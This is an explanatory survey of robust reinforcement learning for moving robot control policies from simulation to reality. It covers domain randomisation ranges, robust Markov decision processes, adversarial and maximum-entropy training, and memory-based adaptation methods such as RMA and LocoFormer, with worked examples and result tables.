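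The choice of $\alpha$ strongly affects how wide the range becomes. Suppose the cart that can hold slopes up to 30 degrees has a perfect policy, and the program draws slopes evenly up to some limit. With $\alpha$ at 90%, the limit stops at about 33 degrees. With $\alpha$ at 50%, it reaches 60 degrees, and half of all training episodes use slopes the cart cannot hold. Tiboni and colleagues point out that a lower $\alpha$ may still produce the policy that copes with more conditions overall, because it trains on more variety. Designers choose one number and a definition of success instead of a long list of ranges, which is easier to manage but still requires judgement. The method has worked on a real arm with seven joints, which pushed a box of unknown weight and balance after training only in simulation.

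Both methods widen the randomisation ranges until the policy begins to struggle, and that point may not match real-world conditions. A capable policy will go on to train with unrealistic values of gravity, for example, and a weaker one may stop before the range includes the friction of the real floor.

### Fitting the range to the target

Designers who can run the real machine during training can also choose the ranges that produce the policy that performs best on it. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, set this up as two nested searches. The inner search trains a policy on a proposed distribution of settings. The outer search tests that policy on the target system and uses the score to propose a better distribution.

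They tried this on two simulated walkers, one-legged and two-legged, with a second physics simulator standing in for reality as the target. Fitting could change both the centre and the spread of each setting. The fitted distribution improved performance on the target over a default distribution by an average of 102% for the one-legged walker and 80% for the two-legged one. The smallest improvements among the five repetitions were 28% and 19%, respectively.

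The crude default used the same variance for every mass, damping coefficient and gravity setting, so an experienced engineer might have closed much of the gap by hand. The outer search also takes a lot of computation, because every proposal requires a complete training run and then a test on the target. On a real robot, those tests take time and sometimes break parts. A less demanding approach is to tune the simulator until its movements resemble recordings of the real machine, but Vuong and colleagues object that designers want a policy that works, and resemblance is only a proxy for that.

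### Fewer settings, better chosen

Some policies transfer from simulation to reality without dynamics randomisation, as Xie and colleagues (2020) showed with a walking policy on a real four-legged robot in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*. When training on varied settings does help, which settings are chosen can matter more than how many.

Engineers usually randomise what they can't measure well, such as friction, and not what they know exactly, such as the length of a leg. Exarchos and colleagues did the reverse with their simulated four-legged robot. During training they varied only four lengths (the upper and lower segments of the front and back legs), each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its true value. They then tested the policy on the normal robot, under the same held-out changes as the policy trained with random dynamics. Each figure is again the best of three runs.

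| Test condition | No randomisation | Dynamics varied | Leg lengths varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9458 | 8346 | 9141 |
| One leg at half strength | 597 | 8010 | 7463 |
| Less torque at high joint speed | 4980 | 5635 | 5112 |
| Joints set at shifted angles | 79 | 220 | 5401 |
| Springy floor | 1636 | 1122 | 5795 |
| Soft floor | 1368 | 508 | 7305 |

Varying the dynamics worked slightly better against the two motor problems, which are themselves changes in dynamics. Varying leg lengths worked far better against all the other problems, and it lowered performance under clean conditions by about 3%, compared with about 12% for varying the dynamics. Exarchos and colleagues suggest that a change in leg length alters the effect of every joint movement and every contact with the ground, so the robot experiences more varied situations, whereas a change in friction matters only while a foot is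 slipping. They didn't test this explanation.

A small experiment on real hardware suggests a different conclusion. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) used one controller to swing up a pendulum hanging from a motorised cart and another to balance it upright. The balancing controller was trained on an accurate model of the cart, with no randomisation, and worked on the real cart straight away. The first swing-up controller was trained in much the same way, but it broke the cart's plastic wheels in less than two seconds by switching the motor voltage from about −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds.

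Xu and Tran then smoothed the voltage with a filter and compared several sets of randomised settings. The simulated tests in the table added strong noise to the readings and commands. In the three rows with randomisation, a curriculum gradually widened the ranges.

| Randomised settings | Successful swing-ups in noisy simulation | Real cart |
|---|---|---|
| None (two policies) | 82 and 83 of 100 | Failed |
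| All physical settings, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Three motor settings and the hinge's friction, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| The three motor settings alone, ±5% | 100 of 100 | Worked |

The evidence is thin, as Xu and Tran acknowledge. The number of settings and the width of the ranges changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Xu and Tran also couldn't run the successful set without its curriculum, because the training script had fixed options. Without a curriculum, the policy trained with four randomised settings never swung the pendulum up, even in a clean simulation, whereas the policy trained with all settings randomised succeeded every time. This difference looks like luck, because if breadth alone had caused the failure, the larger set should have failed too.

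The controller that worked on the real cart had a slightly lower return in the clean simulation than the curriculum-trained controllers that failed, but it ranked first in the noisy simulation. Whatever the cause, anyone who picked a policy by its clean return would have rejected the one that worked.

Exarchos and colleagues got the best results from randomising settings that affect everything the robot does, while Xu and Tran deliberately chose settings with a low to moderate effect. This apparent conflict may reflect their very different targets. Xu and Tran's real cart behaved much like its simulator, so broad variation mostly added conditions that never occurred. Exarchos and colleagues' four-legged robot faced shifted joints and soft floors that were absent from its simulator. A sensible range probably depends on how much the target is likely to differ from the simulator, which is what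 designers know least about.

Randomising widely can also make the trained agent slower. Ferede and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained a single network to race physically different drones, and it flew somewhat slower than networks trained for one drone. A team that often changes airframes might accept the lower speed, but there is little reason to do so with only one drone.

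### When the sampler changes the task

Methods that pick training conditions automatically also change how often the agent sees each one, which can hurt performance even if every condition is realistic. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in games and mazes, where the conditions are levels with different layouts.

A common form of adaptive sampling trains the agent most often on the levels where it predicts its own score least accurately. This discourages memorisation, because an agent that predicts its score on a level perfectly has probably learned to recognise that level. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels in each of 16 video games, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the level being played from the agent's internal signals. The classifier was right 49% of the time after even sampling and 35% after adaptive sampling, compared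 with 0.5% for random guessing.

In 3 of the 16 games, however, adaptive sampling brought no gain on new levels and lowered scores on the training levels. In one of these games, Miner, the gap between scores on training and new levels shrank as Garcin and colleagues added training levels. With even sampling, the gap shrank because scores on new levels rose, but with adaptive sampling it shrank because scores on the training levels fell, which is not better generalisation. The agent was still doing well on the mixture of levels that the sampler chose, but that mixture had drifted away from the original set.

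They measure the drift with a quantity called the ShiftGap:

$$\text{ShiftGap} = \sum_{i} P(i)\,V_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the policy's return on level $i$, $P(i)$ is how often the sampler picks that level, and $L$ is the original set of levels. Suppose half the levels are caves and half are open fields, and the policy scores 80 in caves and 60 in fields. If the sampler picks caves 90% of the time, the policy averages 78 during training but 70 on the original set, so the ShiftGap is 8.

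The drift can be worse when a program generates new levels. Garcin and colleagues built mazes in which the agent sees only the squares next to it. Green moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. Domain randomisation that places tiles anywhere produces mazes in which moss doesn't indicate where the goal is, and an agent that trains on them has no reason to learn the clue. These mazes belong to a different task, even though they are physically possible and not too hard.

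The proposed remedy, DRED, trains a generative model on 512 mazes of the right kind and uses it to produce more in the same style. Early training uses mostly the original mazes, because badly made ones do the most harm at that stage. On 2,048 new mazes, DRED had about 1.2 times the return of the next best method. On unusual layouts that almost never occur in the original set, it solved about twice as many mazes as domain randomisation, which came second. Garcin and colleagues designed the maze task to bring out this problem, so the margins may be smaller elsewhere. DRED also needs a starting set of realistic examples, which an engineer preparing a robot for an unfamiliar building may not have.

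## Training against the worst case

Worst-case training maximises a policy's return under the most harmful condition in a set that designers choose, whereas domain randomisation maximises the average return across conditions.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard that is sometimes icy. Policy A runs and policy B shuffles.

| Policy | Return with grip | Return on ice | Average, ice on 10% of days | Worst case |
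|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 59 | 50 |

A has a much higher average, but B has the better worst case, scoring 50 to A's 0, so choosing by worst case selects B. How often the yard freezes makes no difference. With ice on only one day in a thousand, the choice would still be B, even though it would average about 40 points a day less than A. A's average drops below B's only when there is ice on more than 44% of days.

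However, the result depends heavily on what the permitted set contains. Suppose the engineers treat each day's surface as random and are unsure only how often it freezes, somewhere between 5% and 20% of days. Both policies do worst at 20%, where A averages 80 and B averages 58, so A has the better worst case and is selected.

### A game against the dynamics

The theory starts from the Markov decision process, a model of the reinforcement learning loop in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Engineers usually estimate the probabilities of each next state from data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in those estimates. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible dynamics. The objective is

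$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid \pi, P\,\big]$$

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) interprets this as a game. The decision maker commits to a policy $\pi$, and an adversary who has seen it picks the dynamics $P$ that minimize the policy's expected return $G$.

Solving the game directly would mean searching over every combination of policy and dynamics. Iyengar avoids this by assuming that the adversary may choose separately for each state and action, and that no choice limits its later ones. With this assumption, called rectangularity, the calculation can work backwards from the end of the episode. In each state it finds the worst permitted outcome of every action, then takes the action whose worst outcome is best. That gives the state a value $V$, which the calculation uses one step earlier:

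$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ a possible next state, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ the set of permitted probabilities after action $a$. One large problem becomes many small ones. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed a similar method in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". This claim is mainly about how computation grows with problem size. In Iyengar's unoptimised code, the robust version took nearly twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000.

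Rectangularity also lets the adversary produce outcomes worse than any real situation could. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mixture, but under rectangularity the adversary can use a different mixture at each stage. It can first make all 60 unknown balls green, so the chance of drawing a ball that is not green is only 1/3. It can then make all 60 blue, so the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives a worst-case chance of red of 1/9, which no actual urn could produce.

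A rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the dynamics separately in each state. If a robot doesn't know how slippery a floor is, the adversary can make it slippery where the robot brakes and sticky where it needs to slide. When the real floor has the same friction everywhere, a policy that prepares for this gives up return to guard against a floor that cannot exist. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets "quite conservative", particularly when a few shared causes, such as the weather, influence the dynamics in every state.

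The assumption is more reasonable when conditions have time to change between visits to the same place. Iyengar argues that it may suit a driver choosing roads, because delays can change before the driver returns to the same junction. It suits a data network less well, because a message can return to the same point before conditions there have changed.

Dropping the assumption entirely makes the problem much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that even finding the worst dynamics for one fixed policy may then be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a practical time. The best policy may also need to remember past events, such as an early slip on the floor.

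There are intermediate options. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) describes a weaker assumption under which the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) also discusses sets in which every transition is a mixture of a few underlying factors, and only those factors vary independently. This comes closer to the case of a floor that is slippery throughout for the same reason.

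A robust policy can earn nearly as much as an ordinary one under normal conditions, at least in small problems. Iyengar generated random tasks in which an agent watches a changing process and decides when to stop and collect a reward. He estimated the dynamics from a sample and built permitted sets around the estimates. With sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimates were right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. The two policies chose differently in only a few critical states, which Iyengar suggests may explain why the loss was modest. He calls the experiments preliminary, and they assume that the decision maker can list every state, which nobody can do for a walking robot with a neural-network policy.

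### Adversaries that push, and adversaries that take the controls

Researchers who train neural networks therefore replace the exact calculation with a second learner. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot against an adversary that pushes its body. For a one-legged hopper, for example, the adversary applies a force of limited strength to the foot. The two play a zero-sum game in which the adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between them:

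1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy for several rounds.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed and train the adversary to reduce the robot's return.
3. Repeat.

Pushes can mimic many other modelling errors. If a robot's torso is heavier than the simulator assumed, each step accelerates it less than expected, and a well-placed backward force has much the same effect. Pinto and colleagues therefore tested their policies with altered body mass and friction, neither of which had varied in training. The policies held up better than ones trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary, and Pinto and colleagues report that they also performed better with no disturbance. However, the alternating procedure doesn't guarantee that the robot has met the worst permitted push, because it trains only against the pushes that this particular adversary learned.

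Tessler and colleagues (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary access to the robot's commands instead. They studied two versions, each with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's power. In one version the adversary occasionally replaces the action:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{agent}} & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\ a_{\text{adversary}} & \text{with probability } \alpha\end{cases}$$

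In the other it blends its own action into every command:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{agent}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent chooses a motor torque of +1 and the adversary chooses −1, replacement gives +1 on 90% of steps and −1 on the other 10%, while blending gives 0.8 on every step. The average torque is the same, but replacement resembles a sudden knock and blending resembles a motor that is always a little weak, so a policy trained for one may handle the other badly.

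Tessler and colleagues again updated the two players in alternation, then tested the simulated robots with different masses and rates of random actions. The robots were more robust, and they also scored better without any perturbation. The researchers interpret this as a form of regularisation (a restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training conditions too closely). If they are right, some of the benefit comes from better learning in general rather than from preparation for an opponent.

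### Misleading the senses

An adversary that alters observations leaves the robot and its surroundings untouched. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, let it replace the true state $s$ with any nearby state $\hat{s}$ from a small permitted region $B(s)$. They didn't train a second policy to do this. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each state the agent visits:

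$$\text{penalty}(s)=\kappa\ \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)$$

The measure $D$ compares the policy's action probabilities for the true and the false observation, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. At each update, the program estimates which nearby observation would change the policy's behaviour most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to several standard algorithms and tested the policies on simulated robots and video games under several attacks, including some they devised. The penalty made the policies considerably more robust, and in several tasks it also improved performance without an attack.

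The penalty makes the policy less sensitive to small differences in its observations, which helps only if those differences are unimportant. If two nearby readings require different actions, as when a pole tilts slightly left or slightly right, a large permitted region will push the policy to treat them alike.

Deliberately chosen errors can do much more harm than random ones in the same range. Gu and colleagues compared false observations generated by a language model with uniform random noise between 0.2 and 0.8, using a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. The language model's errors reduced return more, so a test with random noise alone would have made the policy look safer than it was.

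### Rearranging the kitchen

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, attacked the environment's starting state. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for soup, and serve it. One policy controlled both cooks. The adversary could make up to three changes before play began, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Each altered kitchen could have arisen in ordinary play, and the cooks could still make the soup.

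To find harmful changes, a program recorded the trained policy at work and estimated how much each possible change would lower the probability of the policy's usual actions. It discarded changes the policy had often seen and combined the most harmful of the rest. In one layout, a policy scored about 400 in the normal kitchen, 36 with random changes, and 5 with the changes the program chose.

Training directly on the harmful kitchens can fail, because a policy that never delivers soup never receives a reward. Wang and Liu's method, BAT, therefore has two stages. The policy first learns by imitation to behave in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one. It then continues with reinforcement learning on a mixture of the normal kitchen, five kitchens from the attack and five random ones. The attack is computed before this training and the adversary doesn't learn in response, so the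 second stage maximises an average over selected hard cases rather than the true worst case.

The scores below are averages over the published results for six kitchen layouts.

| Training method | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, extended | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, built for small observation errors | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states, no imitation stage | 368 | 193 | 129 |
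| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

BAT has the best average in every column, including the normal kitchen, so its robustness did not lower its average score there. Much of that robustness seems to come from the variety of starting states, though. The third method used the same mixture of starting states without the imitation stage, and it scored about seven times as much as ordinary training under chosen changes. It also beat BAT on that test in two of the six layouts.

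### Robustness from random behaviour

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives a policy some protection against an adversary without the need to train one. It rewards the policy for keeping its behaviour random as well as for completing the task. Entropy, written $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, measures that randomness. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. SAC (soft actor-critic), which like PPO is a common default algorithm, works this way.

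Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective also protects against certain worst-case changes to rewards and dynamics. A single decision shows the idea for rewards. Suppose there are $K$ actions and the adversary subtracts an amount $u(a)$ from the reward $r(a)$ of each. Its budget requires the average of $e^{u(a)}$ over the actions to be at most 1, so it can cut one action's reward only by raising another's. Its best strategy is to take most from the actions the policy uses most, with $u(a)=\log\big(K\pi(a)\big)$. The policy's worst-case reward is then

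$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a)\big[r(a)-u(a)\big]=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,r(a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\log K$$

Since $\log K$ is a constant, maximising expected reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case reward. With two actions, a policy that always picks the same one can lose up to 0.69 points. A policy that splits its choices 90 to 10 loses at most 0.37, and one that chooses evenly loses nothing, because neither action is more likely than the other for the adversary to target.

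The result is weaker for changes in dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine show that maximum-entropy training can maximise a lower bound on the robust objective, but the proof requires positive rewards and a modified reward function. The set of changes it covers also depends on the policy, so an engineer can't choose the range to protect against, such as friction from 0.3 to 1.0. The guarantee applies to the random policy, so it may not hold if developers turn off the randomness after training, as they often do. Randomness also helps little when only one route works, and it is dangerous on a narrow bridge. Eysenbach and Levine claim only that maximising entropy is a simple way to make a policy robust, not that it is the best way.

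### Robust algorithms under perturbations they were not built for

Real disturbances rarely match those an algorithm was designed to resist. RADIAL's designers built it to resist tiny errors in every observed value, but Wang and Liu tested it in Overcooked on misplaced onions. It scored about a third lower in the normal kitchen than extended ordinary training did. In altered kitchens it did somewhat better on average, but worse in two of six layouts under random changes. A policy whose score drops from 248 to 44 is hardly robust. Training on varied kitchens helped far more, without a comparable loss in the normal one.

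*Robust Gymnasium* contains little evidence on whether robust algorithms outperform plain ones, because Gu and colleagues tested the two kinds on different tasks. They tested plain PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with random noise, and the robust algorithms under changes to bodies, physics and objects. The robust algorithms also had clear weaknesses. For example, OMPO, which was designed for shifting dynamics, did much worse on a four-legged robot when gravity varied between one and two times its normal strength and wind varied by 20% either way.

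Gu and colleagues also compared three robust algorithms on a robot arm that opens a door or lifts an object. They changed features in linked pairs, such as the door's distance and the height of its handle. RSC, which is built to resist misleading correlations of this kind, was steadier than both DBC and ATLA. ATLA trains against a learned adversary that alters observations, but without results for PPO or SAC on the same tasks, it isn't clear whether this adversarial training helped. Gu and colleagues trained each method three to five times and present the results mostly as learning curves.

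In *OmniPiano*, Xu and colleagues directly compared five algorithms playing *Clair de Lune* with two simulated hands, adding random noise to either the actions or the rewards.

| Algorithm | What its designers built it for | Result under noise |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Nothing specific (plain) | Among the two best |
| A2P-SAC | Adversarial changes to actions | Among the two best |
| PPO | Nothing specific (plain) | Lower and less stable |
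| SCPO | Disturbed dynamics | Lower and less stable |
| EPPO | Dynamics that change over time | Weakest overall |

Plain SAC therefore did better than two robust algorithms facing noise they weren't built for, and EPPO did worse than the PPO algorithm it extends. The choice of SAC or PPO as the base algorithm seems to have mattered at least as much as adding a robust method. SAC's entropy reward may have helped, as Eysenbach and Levine's theorem suggests. Xu and colleagues point instead to SAC's stable learning from stored experience, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment covers only one piece of music, and Xu and colleagues published curves without a table of final scores, so small differences in the ranking don't mean much.

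Reward scores may also understate the damage. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues had two cooperating policies play Chopin's *Winter Wind* with four hands, and added noise of standard deviation 0.05 to the observations. The reward curves stayed close to those without noise, but the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed notes and is 1 for a perfect performance, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15.

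## Caution or adaptation: what the policy learns

A policy can cope with varied conditions by adopting one behaviour that is acceptable in all of them, or by inferring the current conditions and switching to a behaviour that suits them. In the icy yard, policy A runs every day and policy B shuffles every day. Suppose policy C first pushes one foot sideways to test the ground, which loses 3 points, then runs if the foot grips and shuffles if it slips. It scores 97 with grip and 47 on ice. With ice on 10% of days, C averages 92, compared with 90 for A and 59 for B.

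C, which tests the ground, has a higher average return than A only if more than 6% of days are icy, because it scores 3 points less than A on each dry day and 47 more on each icy one. Below that threshold, training for the best average return produces a policy that never tests the ground. Worst-case training doesn't produce C either, because C's worst return is 47 and B's is 50.

### What memory adds

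Policy C has to remember the result of its test. A policy without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone. Once the foot is back in place, the joint sensors give the same readings on ice as on tarmac, so such a policy has to act the same way on both. It can still react to trouble while it lasts, for example by slowing down when a joint suddenly moves too fast, but it will start running again a moment later.

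Peng and colleagues gave their puck-pushing policy a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network carries forward and updates at every step. The recurrent part receives the current state and the previous action, but not the friction or the masses. The difference between a command and the resulting movement carries information about both. During training only, a second network that predicts the policy's return receives the true settings, which makes its feedback more useful.

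On the real arm, the recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the memoryless one in 67%. Adding the last eight states and actions to the memoryless policy's input, about a third of a second of history, raised its success rate only to 70%. In simulation, the same change brought it close to the recurrent policy (87% against 91%). There were so few real attempts that the differences between them could be chance. We also can't tell from the success rates what the recurrent policy's memory holds. It might help just by smoothing out noisy readings. Peng and colleagues report the test with the crisp packet only for the recurrent policy, so the memoryless one might have coped with it too.

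OpenAI ran a more informative test on its Rubik's cube policy, which also had a recurrent memory. In simulation, successive flips of the cube became faster as a run went on. The researchers interrupted some runs by wiping the policy's memory, resampling the physical settings or disabling a joint. Flips slowed abruptly after each interruption, then sped up again. Wiping the memory is the most useful of the three because it leaves the hand and the cube unchanged. A policy with one cautious behaviour for all cubes would have had little to relearn. The test doesn't show that the real hand recovered in the same way when OpenAI put a glove on it.

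### A teacher that receives the true settings

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the inference separately. Their robot has four legs, weighs about 12 kg and walks without a camera. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

1. A teacher policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning while receiving 17 true settings, which describe the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network first compresses these settings into eight numbers, $z$.
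2. A student network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of sensor readings and actions, by reducing the error $\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2$, where $\hat{z}$ is its estimate.

On the real robot, the student's estimate replaces $z$ and the walking policy stays the same.

The compression matters because different settings can have the same effect. If a heavier load and weaker motors slow the robot in the same way, its movements can't show which is the cause, but the policy may not need that information. A version that estimated the physical settings themselves did considerably worse.

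The student also has to train on bad walking, because recordings of the teacher would never include the stumbles that the student's own errors cause. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the simulated robot walk using the student's early, poor estimates, then trained the student on the histories from those walks, paired with the correct values of $z$.

The table shows results from a simulated test in which the settings changed at random about once a second and ranged slightly beyond those used in training.

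| Policy | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same variety, with no estimate | 62% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates the physical settings | 57% | 1.17 m |
| RMA | 74% | 1.34 m |
| Receives the true settings | 76% | 1.35 m |

The policy in the top row has to rely on caution. RMA closed about 80% of the gap in success between that policy and the one with perfect information, and it also walked further.

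The most direct evidence of adaptation comes from a real robot walking across an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. In the run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, two of the eight estimated numbers shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted after it recovered its rhythm. This suggests that the estimate tracked the surface and not just the stumble. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs.

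With the student switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads of more than 8 kg, but it didn't move forward. With the student on, it carried up to 12 kg. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adaptation, because the walking policy had trained with accurate values of $z$ and never learned to walk without them. Each of these indoor tests had only five trials.

### Telling the policy about its body

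Designers can also give the policy a description of the robot's body. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a single trained policy that reads a robot's masses, joints and connections from its design file. The policy can control walking in robots with two, three or four legs. It also keeps a short memory of recent movements, which helps with balance and disturbances.

However, a design file doesn't change when the robot picks up a load. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Their walking policy trains with a true description of the body, and a separate network then uses 0.4 seconds of movement to estimate the parts that may have changed. They tested it on a real 15.7 kg four-legged robot, with ten trials per condition.

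| Extra load | Description of the normal body | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg | 3 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Restricting the joints of one leg gave a similar pattern. Li and colleagues estimated physical quantities directly, which had worked badly for Kumar and colleagues. Direct estimation may have worked here because only the load and the joint ranges varied in the estimator's training data.

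In simulation, a policy using the estimated description also outperformed one that mapped recent history directly to actions. Li and colleagues cite LocoFormer, a long-memory system, as the basis for the second policy, but the version they describe uses a short history, so the comparison is weak evidence against long memories.

### Learning across falls

The policy in *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) receives only a running record of its observations, with no description of the robot's body and no separate estimator. The network can use many seconds of this record, and a six-layer version could in principle use about 18 seconds. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on roughly 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, and varied the robots' masses, joints and motor control widely.

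Each training episode contains several attempts at walking. The memory carries over when the robot falls, and the return adds up the rewards from all the attempts. A clumsy first attempt can therefore lead to a higher total return by improving the later ones, much as policy C's 3-point test does.

Liu and colleagues then tested the policy in simulation on ten robot models it had never encountered, each in 1,000 randomised environments. The score, from 0 to 1, measures progress towards a random goal.

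| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Smaller recurrent memory (GRU), same training | 0.37 |
| Description of the body, short memory | 0.78 |
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 |

The GRU policy had a memory and the same training, so having a memory does not guarantee that a policy will learn to use it well. Practice helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, where it raised LocoFormer's score from 0.87 to 0.96. On the same robot, the policy with a short memory and a description of the robot's body scored only 0.07.

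Liu and colleagues also looked for adaptation inside the network. They ran it on four variants of a humanoid robot and averaged the signals in one layer. The signals were similar in the first second but had formed separate clusters by the fifth, so the network had come to distinguish the bodies without being given a description of them.

On real hardware, a rolling robot began to walk when the researchers locked its wheels, and went back to rolling when they unlocked them. Another robot, balancing on two legs without ankle motors, fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place before learning to move by swinging its thighs widely. Liu and colleagues put this delay at 7 to 8 seconds in one passage and tens of seconds in another. These demonstrations come without success rates, so they don't show how reliable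 the adaptation is. Training took about 500 times as much computing power as training for a single robot.

Skild AI, the company behind LocoFormer, has since announced S1, a more general robot model. The company says S1 can also learn from recent experience without retraining (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

A policy with access to history can also learn the wrong lesson. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for robot arms, reports that always supplying the most recent stretch of history in training led to a "degenerate shortcut". The model's designers sampled the history at random instead. One plausible reason for the shortcut is that a policy that can copy its last few actions has little need to learn about its body.

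### What theory says about memory

Chen and colleagues treat each of the simulator's $N$ combinations of settings as a Markov decision process and define the sim-to-real gap as the policy's shortfall in the real one, $\mathcal{M}^*$:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

The first term is the return of the best policy for that process, and the second is the return of the trained policy $\pi$.

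An invented example shows why memory matters here. A robot presses one of two buttons at each of 100 steps. One button gives 1 point per press and the other gives nothing, and the rewarded button is picked at random for each episode. A memoryless policy averages 50 points however it chooses, while a policy that uses the result of its first press to choose the rest averages 99.5. If the episode is twice as long, the memoryless policy misses an average of 100 points instead of 50, while the policy with memory still misses only half a point.

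Chen and colleagues prove something similar for much richer problems. Written out in full, their upper bound on the gap of the policy with the best average is

$$c\,D\sqrt{N^3 H\log(NH)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $c$ is a constant and $D$ limits how long the agent needs, on average, to get from any state to any other. To prove such bounds, they construct an adaptive policy by hand and show that its gap is small in every process. The policy with the best average can't do worse than this on average, so its own gap must also be limited. When the processes are clearly distinguishable, the hand-built policy tries the most informative actions and eliminates the processes that don't fit the results until one remains. The gap then grows only with a power of $\log H$. A memoryless policy can't carry out this elimination.

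The bound guarantees little for short episodes. Suppose $N$ and $D$ are both 10, $c$ is 1 and the robot can earn at most 1 point per step. The bound is then consistent with complete failure in any episode shorter than about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 actions per second. Real policies may do far better than the bound guarantees.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the best average, which nobody can confirm for a large neural network, and that this policy can use the whole history of the episode. LocoFormer's memory covers only some seconds of that history, and RMA's student covers half a second. The theorem also assumes that the process stays fixed throughout an episode, so it doesn't apply to a floor that becomes icy halfway across.

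### How adaptation fails

An estimator always produces some estimate, even in conditions unlike any in its training. If a rope were pulling a robot backwards, for example, the movement might resemble that of a heavily loaded robot, and the policy would respond as if the robot were carrying a load. Sometimes this works well enough. Kumar and colleagues' robot carried 12 kg after training with at most 6 kg, and it crossed a foam mattress though it had never trained on soft ground. A policy can also fail within its training range. Li and colleagues trained with up to 7 kg of extra weight, and their real robot failed half its trials with 5 kg.

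Conditions can also change faster than the policy can infer them. RMA's student bases its estimate on the last half-second, in which the robot covers about 17 cm at the highest speed that its training rewarded. If it crosses a narrow patch of ice, its front feet may be back on dry ground before the record contains only movement on ice. A longer record can give a better estimate but takes longer to reflect a change. Li and colleagues got their most accurate estimates from about 50 steps of history but chose 20 as a compromise. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) describes a version of RMA for two-legged robots that uses about two seconds of history.

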